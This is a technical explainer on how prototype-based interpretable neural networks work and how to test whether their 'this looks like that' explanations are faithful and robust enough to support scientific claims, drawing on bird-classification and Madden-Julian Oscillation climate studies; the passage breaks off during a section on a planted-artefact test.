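# How to test whether prototype explanations are faithful and robust enough to serve as scientific justifications

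## What a prototype explanation is and how a model produces it

A prototype explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by pointing to learned examples, called prototypes, that the new input resembles. For example, a bird classifier might label a photograph "clay-colored sparrow", draw a box around the bird's head, and show beside it the head of a sparrow from its training photographs. The usual shorthand is "this looks like that". In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), "this" is a part of the new image, "that" is a prototype, and the similarities between them determine the predicted class.

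Most other explanation methods use a separate procedure to estimate which parts of the input mattered to a neural network that has already been trained. Different procedures can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, as in the climate research that Narayanan and Bergen (2026) cite in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*. A prototype model compares the input with its prototypes as part of calculating the prediction, so the explanation should show how the model reached its answer, though whether it does depends on the details of the calculation. The template for later prototype models was ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network" that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* for recognising birds and cars.

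### From a photograph to a grid of feature vectors

ProtoPNet receives a photograph as a table of numbers, with three colour values for each of its 224 by 224 pixels, and first passes it through a neural network called the backbone. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by trial and correction on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used standard backbones already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and added two small layers.

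The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of locations. Each of the 49 locations holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. The space of all such vectors is called the latent space. No single number in a vector has an agreed meaning, but training pushes image parts that matter for the same species towards similar vectors. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the top-left vector corresponds to the top-left of the picture, although the pixels that can influence that vector (its receptive field) may extend well beyond that corner.

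### Scoring a match

A prototype is another list of numbers, of the same length as a feature vector. ProtoPNet has ten for each class, which makes 2,000 for 200 bird species. To compare a prototype with one location of the grid, the model subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. The result, d, is the squared distance, and the similarity score is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

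where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero.

With ε = 0.0001, a near match at d = 0.02 scores log(1.02 / 0.0201), or about 3.93, and a far match at d = 4 scores log(5 / 4.0001), or about 0.22. An exact match scores the maximum, 9.21, and very distant vectors score close to zero. Reducing d by 0.01 raises the near match's score from 3.93 to 4.61 but raises the far match's score by only about 0.0005. Explanations display strong matches, and the scores of these matches change most when the feature vector shifts slightly.

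Published versions of the formula differ. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) prints it with the distance instead of the squared distance. That version would give the same near match a score of 2.09. Anyone reproducing a test should check which version the code computes before comparing scores.

Repeating the comparison at all 49 locations gives a similarity map for each prototype. The model keeps only the highest score in each map, called the prototype's activation, so a feature that appears twice counts no more than one that appears once. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow gives an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With ε at 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

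### Adding up the evidence

For each class, the last layer multiplies every activation by a weight and adds the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction, and the softmax function converts the totals into probabilities. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report match scores of 6.499 for a prototypical head and 4.392 for a prototypical wing. At a weight of 1, those two matches add 10.891 to the woodpecker class's total.

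A later training step pushes the negative weights towards zero, because the designers wanted less reasoning of the form "it resembles species A, so it is not species B". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these models, describes the final weights as all positive, but the original method does not enforce that. An evaluator has to look at the trained model's weights to know whether resemblance to one species counts against another.

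### Projection

Training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. It penalises misclassification, training images that have no feature vector close to a prototype of their own class, and feature vectors that lie close to a prototype of a different class. At this stage a prototype is only a point in latent space and doesn't correspond to any photograph, so there is nothing to show a user.

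Projection fixes this by replacing each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype is then exactly the vector that the backbone computed for one location in one training photograph. The designers then refit the last layer and may repeat the whole cycle.

Moving the prototypes could change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for an image the model classified correctly before projection, the prediction stays the same if projection moves the prototypes only a little and the winning class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ. Here Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a prototype may move. The proof also assumes weights of exactly 1 within a class and 0 across classes. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is always above 10 log 2, or 6.93, so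 the guarantee requires a lead of more than 13.8 points. The woodpecker's head and wing together contribute fewer than 11. The theorem makes it plausible that projection does little harm to a well-trained model, but measuring accuracy before and after projection is a more useful check.

Some later models skip projection. ProtoPFormer, a version for a newer type of backbone, left it out because it lowered accuracy. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, object that the nearest training patch to an unprojected prototype can be arbitrarily far away, so a picture of that patch cannot explain the model's reasoning. This objection seems decisive for scientific use, because without projection or some equivalent, the "that" in "this looks like that" doesn't refer to anything definite.

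### The picture shown to the user

The software makes the heat map and the box after the calculation described so far. It first enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, filling in the values between grid points with smooth curves (cubic interpolation, according to *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023)). The heat map is this enlarged map, laid over the photograph in colour. To make the box, the software finds the pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the map and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them. It produces the picture of the prototype by running the same procedure on the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

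The box always covers more than the single grid cell whose score entered the prediction, because the top 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, while one cell covers 1,024 when the image divides evenly. The cut-off is also relative to the map's own values, so a prototype that matches nothing in the image still gets a box, and only the score beside it shows that the match is weak.

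### The bird dataset

Most of the tests in this field use CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to filter and annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). Most species have about 60 images. Each image has a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and labels for 312 visual attributes such as belly colour. Evaluators use the dataset largely because the part positions let them check whether a prototype that lands on a wing in one photograph also lands on a wing in the next.

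The dataset has weaknesses as a testing ground. The annotators were not ornithologists, and Wah and colleagues expect more error and subjectivity in the part and attribute labels than in the species labels. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, so the training data of a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may include some of the test photographs.

In tests by Chen and colleagues on photographs cropped to the bird, single ProtoPNets scored between 76.1 and 80.2 per cent accuracy. The same backbones without prototypes scored between 74.6 and 82.3 per cent, and the largest loss from adding the prototype layer was 3.5 percentage points. Three networks trained on uncropped photographs did worse, scoring between 72.7 and 75.7 per cent each. These figures measure only classification accuracy, and a model can name the bird correctly while its explanation is wrong.

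### Variants and other kinds of data

Later designs keep the comparison with learned parts and change what surrounds it:

- ProtoTree, by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, places about 200 prototypes at the forks of a decision tree, where the presence or absence of each one steers the image towards a species in about eight steps.
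- TesNet, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, pushes the prototypes within a class to point in perpendicular directions, so that they overlap less, and scores a match by how far a feature vector extends along the prototype's direction.
- ProtoPool, by Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, lets all classes draw on one pool of 202 prototypes and subtracts the average similarity across the image from the highest, which favours narrow matches.
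- PIP-Net, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, drops the distance, gives each prototype its own output in the network, trains that output to agree on two altered views of the same patch, and can abstain when it finds no relevant prototype.
- ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, uses a vision transformer (a backbone that processes an image as a set of small tiles) and builds each prototype from several tiles that can shift relative to one another.

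Prototype models also differ in how they measure similarity. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 models. Eight use ordinary distance, and several others use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. Because these measures have different scales, a threshold chosen for one can't be applied to another. The choice of measure also affects training. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, found that using an angular measure in the original ProtoPNet makes training much less sensitive to the choice of settings.

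Less work has been done outside images. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 deal with images, four with sequences, two with text, and one each with graphs, sound and video. For time series, Narayanan and Bergen point to earlier networks that learn separate prototypes for each measured variable. *AudioProtoPNet* (2024) treats a recording as a spectrogram, a picture of pitch against time, and looks for sound patterns typical of a bird's songs and calls. *ProtGNN* (2021) compares whole graphs, which are networks of linked nodes, with prototype graphs.

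The method had to change for gridded climate data because position matters there in a way it does not for a bird's beak. *This Looks Like That There* (Barnes, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoLNet, which learns a map of where each prototype counts, so the same pattern can have a different weight near the equator than near a pole. Narayanan and Bergen go further and give each physical variable its own prototypes, so an explanation can separate one variable's contribution from another's.

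### Four claims inside "this looks like that"

Someone who sees a boxed patch, a prototype and a score will likely draw four conclusions, which the architecture supports to different degrees.

One claim implied by a prototype explanation is that the boxed region caused the match. The calculation establishes which grid location scored highest, but matching that location to a patch of pixels requires enlarging the grid of scores to fit the photograph. This assumes that each feature vector describes the part of the photograph directly beneath it, which can be false when the receptive field is wide.

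The reader will also assume that the matches caused the prediction. This is the assumption ProtoPNet supports best, because its class totals are weighted sums of activations only. But the sum may include 2,000 activations and a user sees only a handful of matches, so the matches shown may not be enough to determine the prediction.

Nothing in the formula or in projection ensures that the match would survive an irrelevant change, such as slightly different lighting or a little noise, though people may also believe that it would. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* reports that changes too small for people to see moved the match to arbitrary parts of the image.

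The last belief is that the prototype shows something real and meaningful. Projection guarantees only that the patch exists in a training photograph, so the patch may not show a trait an ornithologist would use, or even the bird. Chen and colleagues found that some of their prototypes corresponded to background, and offered a way to prune them. This belief can be false even when the other three are true. For example, a medical classifier might correctly box a scanner mark in the corner of an X-ray, base its prediction on the mark, and do so under any lighting, but the explanation would still contain no evidence about the disease.

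## Deciding what the prototype is meant to justify

The explanation from the scanner-mark classifier would help an engineer looking for faults, but not a radiologist studying the disease. An evaluator therefore has to know what someone intends to assert on the strength of a prototype before choosing any tests. The assertion may concern:

- one prediction, as in "the network called this X-ray positive because of the mark in its corner", which needs evidence about that X-ray only;
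- the model in general, as in "the network relies on corner marks", which needs evidence from a representative set of X-rays, including those the network gets wrong;
- the phenomenon, as in "the disease produces this shadow on the lung", which needs evidence about patients as well as about the network.

### Prototypes with a location

Climate data show that one of these claims can hold without another. Barnes and colleagues first tried ProtoLNet, which learns where on a map each prototype matters, on artificial maps that loosely resemble areas of high and low pressure. A map belongs to class 0 if its upper-left and lower-right quarters are both below average, to class 1 if its upper-left and lower-left quarters are both above average, and to class 2 otherwise. ProtoLNet classified 96 per cent of the test maps correctly, against 98 per cent for an ordinary network. A prototype network without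 location learning scored 32 per cent, no better than guessing.

The researchers wrote the rule themselves, so they could compare the network's explanations with the right answer, though the results don't support any conclusions about real weather. For one class 0 map, the two prototypes that counted most were a low in the upper left and a low in the lower right, which contributed 8.8 and 5.2 points. A scientist can claim that those matches added 14 points towards class 0 for that map. The gap between 96 and 32 per cent also supports the general claim that the model uses location. The broader claim that the model follows the rule rests on its accuracy and three worked examples, so anyone making it should check the top prototypes for all 1,800 test maps.

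The real task concerns the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of wind and storms that forms over the Indian Ocean and travels east into the Pacific in a cycle of roughly 30 to 60 days. Meteorologists divide the cycle into eight phases according to where the storms are, and Barnes and colleagues add a phase 0 for days when the pattern is weak. The network has to identify the phase from one day's tropical maps of upper-level wind, lower-level wind, and outgoing longwave radiation, which is heat escaping to space and is low over tall storm clouds.

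Barnes and colleagues trained ProtoLNet on 89 of the years from 1900 to 2010 and tested it on the other 22. It classified the phase correctly on 73 per cent of test days, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. A prototype network that did not use location never exceeded 30 per cent. Each prototype is a region of the map on a particular historical date. When ProtoLNet labelled 14 October 2008 as phase 2, the largest contribution came from a resemblance to the western Indian Ocean on 18 November 1914. Both days had easterly winds aloft, westerly winds below and strong storms. A prototype from 23 March 1988 contributed most to 98 per cent of the network's correct phase 4 classifications.

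A scientist can assert that the 1914 prototype contributed more than any other to the label for 14 October 2008, but not that this match alone produced the label, because other prototypes also contributed. The 98 per cent figure supports a claim about how the model recognises phase 4, but only on days it classifies correctly. Accuracy within each phase was about 70 to 80 per cent, so the figure excludes a fifth or more of the phase 4 days.

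The prototypes are not enough to justify calling 23 March 1988 a textbook phase 4 day. Barnes and colleagues present them as a way to find dates with typical behaviour, and the most frequent prototypes move east from phase 2 onwards, as the real storms do. But the phase labels come from an index that meteorologists calculate from the same three variables the network receives. They average each variable over the latitudes near the equator, compare the result with two fixed patterns and convert the comparison into a phase. ProtoLNet therefore learned to approximate a formula applied to its own inputs. Sensible-looking prototypes are evidence that it recovered part of that formula, but they provide no independent evidence about whether the formula defines the phases well or what drives the storms east.

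### Separate prototypes for each variable

Narayanan and Bergen's extension gives each variable its own prototypes. They first tested it on images with three layers of handwritten digits. The label is the even digit in layer 2 if the digits in layers 2 and 3 are on the right, and the odd digit in layer 3 if they are on the left. The digit in layer 1 does not affect the label. The new network scored 97.8 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary network and 68.5 per cent for a network whose prototypes span all the layers.

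The final weights mostly followed the rule, with values near zero for irrelevant layers. For eight of the ten labels, the prototype that most often scored highest showed the matching digit, but for label 8 it showed a 2, and for label 5 it showed a blank patch. Narayanan and Bergen point out that a blank right-hand side is a sign of an odd label, but it fits 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally well, so it cannot explain why the network predicted 5. So an accurate model's typical explanation can be unsatisfactory for some classes.

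On the Madden-Julian Oscillation, the network identified the correct phase on 55.3 per cent of test days and came within one phase on 80.5 per cent. An ordinary network identified the correct phase on 52.5 per cent. The test set covers 1,095 days, so the difference is about 31 days, or roughly one cycle of the oscillation. This supports Narayanan and Bergen's conclusion that separate prototypes do not reduce accuracy, but does not show that they improve it. The scores aren't comparable with ProtoLNet's 73 per cent, because the two studies used different data and phase labels.

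Separate prototypes allow more specific claims about one prediction. For one phase 3 day, the largest contribution (2.213) came from a pattern of longwave radiation over the Indian Ocean on 30 March 2014, and the next largest (0.767) from an upper-level wind pattern over the Pacific. A scientist can therefore say that the first match contributed nearly three times as much as the second, which a prototype combining all three variables could not support.

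Narayanan and Bergen tested a claim about the model in general by adding a fourth variable of random noise and retraining the network. The prototypes for the noise received weights near zero, which is good evidence that training discards a variable unrelated to the label. A scanner mark is a harder case because it predicts the label in the training data, and the noise test can't show whether the network would ignore such a mark.

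Narayanan and Bergen conclude from the similar weights of the three real variables that all three contribute to classifying the phase. But the phase labels come from longwave radiation alone. The result suggests that wind helps predict a label calculated without it, but does not show that wind defines a phase or moves the storms. The design also adds up the evidence one variable at a time, so a wind pattern contributes the same amount whether or not the matching storm pattern is present. A finding that wind and storms act independently would therefore come from the architecture.

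### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations would not close this gap. They discuss post hoc explanations, which a separate method extracts from a network after training. They call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the model. A claim about how the phenomenon works also requires the model to work the same way as the phenomenon, which neither reliability nor faithfulness establishes.

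DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right, which happened to predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance, which exposed the shortcut.

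Testing at new hospitals doesn't help if the shortcut works there too. Suppose sick patients at every hospital tested lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A network that detects posture would then make the same predictions as one that detects disease. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could edit an existing image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, but they would need some knowledge of the disease to know which case to test.

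Oh and Jin then remove the shortcut. They imagine two models that agree with nature on every input, but only one reaches its answers by the steps that occur in nature. Both models are perfectly reliable, and a correct description of either is perfectly faithful. A scientist would have equally good evidence for a belief about the phenomenon with either model, but the belief would be true only with the model that follows nature's steps. Reliability and faithfulness therefore can't justify the belief.

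ProtoLNet, for example, finds the phase by comparing patches of the map with 90 prototypes, whereas the meteorologists' index compares averaged maps with two fixed patterns. Even if ProtoLNet were 100 per cent accurate and so agreed with the index every day, a correct account of ProtoLNet would not describe how the index works, let alone how the atmosphere works.

The argument does not affect claims about prediction, as Oh and Jin accept. A critic could fairly add that a model that matched nature on every possible input, including inputs produced by experiment, would show how the outcome depends on those inputs, even if the steps in between remained unknown. But a network that is wrong on 27 per cent of test days is far from meeting that condition.

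Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis, provided that existing theory, evidence from a better-understood system or a feasible experiment connects the hypothesis to the world. In Narayanan and Bergen's network for classifying land use from satellite images, for example, the top prototypes for rivers and lakes came mostly from infrared bands, including a short-wave band in which earlier research had found that water shows up well. For roads and buildings, many came from the band that detects aerosols (fine particles in the air), but Narayanan and Bergen give no comparable reason for this, so the aerosol result is at most a lead to follow up.

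### Do models built around prototypes escape the argument?

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), two of whom helped design ProtoPNet, argue that high-stakes decisions should use models designed so that people can follow their reasoning, wherever such models are possible. They compare a post hoc heat map to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the garden but doesn't say how. A prototype model is more like an agent who shows the client similar houses and uses them to work out the price.

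A prototype network's explanation and prediction share the same weighted sum, which addresses the worry that a post hoc method may misdescribe the model. However, Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may not fully understand what the backbone does before that sum. They also warn that a prototype may capture something irrelevant, such as text printed on a medical scan. In their view, an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and users may well decide not to. A doctor who rejects the printed text relies on medical knowledge, which is the kind of outside knowledge that Oh and Jin say a scientific claim requires.

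Oh and Jin also consider models with built-in structure. If designers force a model to follow the known causal steps of a phenomenon, a faithful explanation can describe those steps correctly, but only because the designers put them there. At finer levels of detail, the model can still work differently from nature. Prototype networks have an even weaker connection to the phenomenon, because their built-in structure is a method of classification. A network may compare current conditions with those of November 1914, but the atmosphere does not produce storms that way. The argument therefore applies fully to prototype networks when the claim is about the phenomenon. Their advantage is in supporting claims about a prediction or the model.

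Even claims about the model need care, because equally accurate networks can weight their prototypes differently. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, kept the backbone and prototypes of a trained network fixed and looked for other final-layer weights that worked about as well. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on a rather different one, while performance stayed similar. Across networks for birds, cars and dogs, accuracy held up when they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. These results show that the training data often don't determine which prototypes matter, although the networks need not agree on every input and so don't exactly match Oh and Jin's thought experiment. Barnes and colleagues report that ProtoLNet's accuracy barely changed over six more random starts, but stable accuracy doesn't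 guarantee that 23 March 1988 would rank first again.

A prototype is also not meaningful just because the model's accuracy depends on it. Donnelly and colleagues removed nine prototypes that looked irrelevant or redundant from a skin-lesion classifier with 21, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. A tenth also looked irrelevant, but accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent when they forced its removal along with the others.

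Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, repeat a warning from other geoscientists against drawing scientific conclusions from post hoc explanations without rigorous hypothesis testing. They recommend prototype models as an alternative, but the same warning should apply to prototypes.

### Robustness as evidence of faithfulness

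Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who are not doctors. One unit becomes active whenever the model chooses the Spanish masculine article. The unit might detect doctors or it might detect men. No example in the training data can settle which, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could. As with the X-rays, where researchers needed a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, the remedy is to find or create an input for which the two interpretations predict different results.

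Robustness is only partial evidence, though. A box always drawn around the centre of the photograph would stay the same under any lighting but reveal nothing about the network's computation. If a network uses different features in dim light, a faithful explanation should change too. Lee and colleagues call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and also want interpretations to predict what the model will do in new conditions. Their argument is compatible with Oh and Jin's, because a robust and faithful explanation is still an explanation of the model.

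### What to write down before testing

Lee and colleagues also require claims to be falsifiable, so some possible result must be able to show them wrong. The climate studies show why an evaluator should write that result down in advance. Barnes and colleagues note that one might expect the phase 1 prototypes to lie over the western Indian Ocean, but most lie over the middle of the Pacific. They suggest that the network may be detecting winds from an event that is just forming or from an earlier one that is dying out, and they call for more research. That response is reasonable in exploratory work, but in a test of whether the prototypes are physically sensible, a prototype in the wrong ocean should count against the claim unless the evaluator allowed for it beforehand.

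The written record should state the claim, the inputs it covers, the changes that should not matter and the result that would count as failure. The claim should identify the trained network and use a precise verb, since "contributed most" and "was needed" require different tests. The inputs should include cases the model gets wrong. The number of inputs can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Narayanan and Bergen's 1,095 test days contain only about 18 to 36 cycles, because each cycle lasts 30 to 60 days, and neighbouring days are far from independent.

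Which changes should not matter depends on the subject. A mirrored photograph of a sparrow still shows a sparrow, but mirroring a map of the tropics moves the storms to a different ocean. For weather maps, it is safer to add noise within the measurement error or switch to another weather dataset, though even that switch can alter the correct label. The phase index that Barnes and colleagues calculated from their dataset correlates at about 0.9 with the index from observations, so days near the boundary between two phases may change label. The evaluator should decide in advance whether to count those days.

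The record for ProtoLNet might look like this. The 80 per cent threshold is an example, and a climate scientist would choose the actual threshold to suit the intended use.

| | One prediction | The model in general | The phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The match with 18 November 1914 was needed for the phase 2 label on 14 October 2008 | The prototype from 23 March 1988 is the largest contributor on phase 4 days | Low-level westerly winds over the Indian Ocean, as on 23 March 1988, are typical of phase 4 |
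| Inputs | The maps for that day | All phase 4 test days, including those the network misclassified | Observed phase 4 events from years outside the training data |
| Changes that should not matter | Noise within the measurement error | The same noise, or a switch to another weather dataset | A new random start in training, or a phase index calculated without wind |
| Failure | The label remains phase 2 after the evaluator sets that prototype's contribution to zero | The prototype leads on fewer than 80 per cent of those days | The winds are no more common in phase 4 than in the other phases |

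The last column specifies an index without wind because the index that Barnes and colleagues used includes wind, which would make the claim partly true by definition. Only climate scientists can judge whether they recognise the pattern as meaningful, which is a separate question. If a claim fails, the evaluator may replace it with a weaker one, such as one limited to the winter months, but should test the new claim on data that were not used to form it.

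## Testing whether the highlighted region drives the match

A claim such as "the network matched this bird's head to that one" can be false regardless of how the match affects the prediction, because the pixels inside the box may not have produced the match. The box shows only the position of the grid cell that best matched the prototype. An evaluator also needs to know which pixels determined that cell's feature vector and how much the match would change without them.

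### Why the box can be in the wrong place

The original ProtoPNet's backbone is a convolutional network, which calculates each value from a small window of the layer below, often three cells by three. Every extra layer widens the receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect one value. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the final receptive field of ResNet-50, a common backbone, as 427 by 427 pixels. ProtoPNet's photographs are 224 pixels wide, so a single feature vector can depend on the whole image.

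Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a two-layer network to prove that the position of a grid cell need not match the position of the pixels that activated it. The input is a 3 by 3 image in which the top-left pixel is 1 and the rest are 0. Each layer adds a border of zeros around its input, slides a 3 by 3 window over it, and copies the value in the window's top-left corner.

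The first layer moves its window one cell at a time and shifts the image one step down and to the right, so the 1 moves to the centre. The second layer moves its window two cells at a time and produces a 2 by 2 grid. Its last window has the centre of the image in its top-left corner, so the 1 ends up in the bottom-right cell. If the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, as ProtoPNet does, the result highlights the bottom right, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

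The example shows that position does not guarantee that the region in the box drives the match. But a trained network is unlikely to have weights like these, so we need tests on real networks to measure how often the box is wrong.

Wolf and colleagues also compare ProtoPNet's pictures with a set of axioms for attribution, which means dividing the credit for an output among the pixels of the input. They find that the standard procedure breaks four of them:

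- Dummy: a pixel that has no effect on the output should get no credit. In the tiny network, the bottom-right pixel gets credit for nothing.
- Completeness: the credits should add up to the difference in output between the image and a reference image. ProtoPNet's match comes from a single cell, so the values spread over the enlarged map do not add up to it.
- Sensitivity: a pixel that changes the output should get some credit. Cropping the map at the 95th percentile gives none to the pixels below the cut-off, even if they affected the match.
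- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of other outputs, its credits should be the same weighted sum of their credits. The logarithm between ProtoPNet's distances and its class totals prevents this when the credits describe distances.

The linearity failure seems the least serious because the class total is still an exact weighted sum of the activations. An evaluator can avoid it by explaining activations instead of distances. The dummy failure matters more because it can lead a scientist to study the wrong part of the image.

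### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

A deletion test measures how well the highlighting identifies the pixels behind a match. The evaluator ranks the pixels by how strongly they are highlighted, removes them in stages from the highest-ranked down, and records the strength of the match after each stage. If the ranking is good, the match should weaken quickly. A network needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it with a neutral value such as zero.

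Wolf and colleagues used this test to compare the standard picture with their own method, ProtoPFaith, which is based on Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. ProtoPFaith uses them to divide the match score among the pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the match score when that pixel is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the pixels could be added.

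Suppose a blank image scores 0, pixel A alone scores 1, pixel B alone scores 2, and both together score 5. Pixel A raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 2. Pixel B raises it by 2 or 4 respectively, so its value is 3. The two values add up to 5, as completeness requires. An exact calculation for a photograph would need the output for every possible group of pixels, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation, which still takes about 90 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. ProtoPFaith also requires a modified ProtoPNet, without the logarithm and with capped feature values.

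Wolf and colleagues started with the training image that had supplied each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is exactly zero. They set pixels to zero in the order the heatmap ranked them and subtracted each new distance from the original one, so a more negative score means a better heatmap. For a bird classifier, the standard heatmap scored −0.0004 and ProtoPFaith's scored −3.72. The scores were −0.0018 and −1.85 for a dog classifier, and −0.0014 and −8.82 for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In all eight networks tested, ProtoPFaith's score was more than 1,000 times as large in magnitude.

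This test favours ProtoPFaith because Shapley values estimate what happens when pixels take a baseline value, and the test then gives pixels such a value. Setting scattered pixels to zero also produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the unfamiliar input may cause part of the change. An evaluator can reduce both problems by repeating the test with blurred or noisy replacements and by including a random ranking for comparison, which Wolf and colleagues did not do. The factor of 1,000 therefore does not reliably show how much worse the standard picture is. The direction of the result is more credible, because studies of methods that do not use Shapley values agree with it.

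Wolf and colleagues admit that their maps are "harder to interpret". The maps cover much of the photograph, often including the background, so there is no small patch to show a user. On the X-rays, the maps highlighted parts of the lung, whereas almost all the standard pictures of the prototypes highlighted the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes draw on most of the image. If so, no small box could describe such a prototype correctly, and "this part looks like that part" is the wrong kind of claim to make about it.

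### Comparing ways of drawing the region

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues compared the standard enlargement with two methods that trace the match back through the network. SmoothGrads estimates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the match, averaged over ten noisy copies of the image. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) introduced the other method, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), in *This looks more like that*.

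PRP assigns all of the prototype's activation to the winning grid cell. It divides this amount among the numbers in the cell's feature vector, giving more to those closest to the corresponding numbers in the prototype. It then works backwards through the layers to the pixels, dividing each unit's amount among the units that fed it in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a unit's amount is 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

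Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened at most 2 per cent of the pixels, or about 1,000 in a 224 by 224 image, to avoid confusing the network with heavily damaged photographs. They recorded the share of the similarity score that remained at the winning cell and averaged it over deletions from 0 to 2 per cent. A result near 1 means that the removed pixels hardly mattered. These are the averages for test images, with ResNet-50 as the backbone:

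| Network and data | Standard picture | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The standard picture beats a random ranking in every row, but only narrowly for ProtoTree. PRP does best in this table, but SmoothGrads did slightly better with a VGG19 backbone (0.68 against PRP's 0.70), so an evaluator should compare methods on the network in question. The results also vary widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.34 for the three non-random methods, so a method with a good average can still produce a poor picture for a particular bird.

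An inaccurate visualisation can make a model seem to rely on the background when it doesn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the patches that had less than 5 per cent of their area on the bird. For ProtoTree, 51.9 per cent of test patches fell below this threshold with the standard visualisation, but only 0.5 per cent did with PRP. A user of the standard visualisation would wrongly conclude that half the matches were to background such as branches and sky. PRP's figure is believable because PRP also did better in the deletion test; landing on the bird would not by itself prove that a patch is faithful. Some reliance on background may still be real, since 16.6 per cent of test patches for ProtoPNet with VGG19 fell below the threshold even with PRP.

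Xu-Darme and colleagues also extended the deletion to 10 per cent of the pixels in the prototypes' own training images, following PRP's ranking. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the score fell below a fifth of its original value before they had removed 2 per cent of the pixels, while for ProtoTree they had to remove about 7 per cent. So most of the score can depend on a small area even when the receptive field covers the whole photograph. Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that prototypes draw on most of the image can still be true, because removing a few essential pixels can destroy a match that many other pixels also influence.

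### A planted artefact

Nobody knows which region the highlighting should mark in an ordinary photograph of a bird. Gautam and colleagues made a case with a known answer by adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of road signs. They then trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of five types of sign. It recognised 100 per cent of the test stop signs with the square but only 6.5 per cent of those without it, so it clearly relied on the square.

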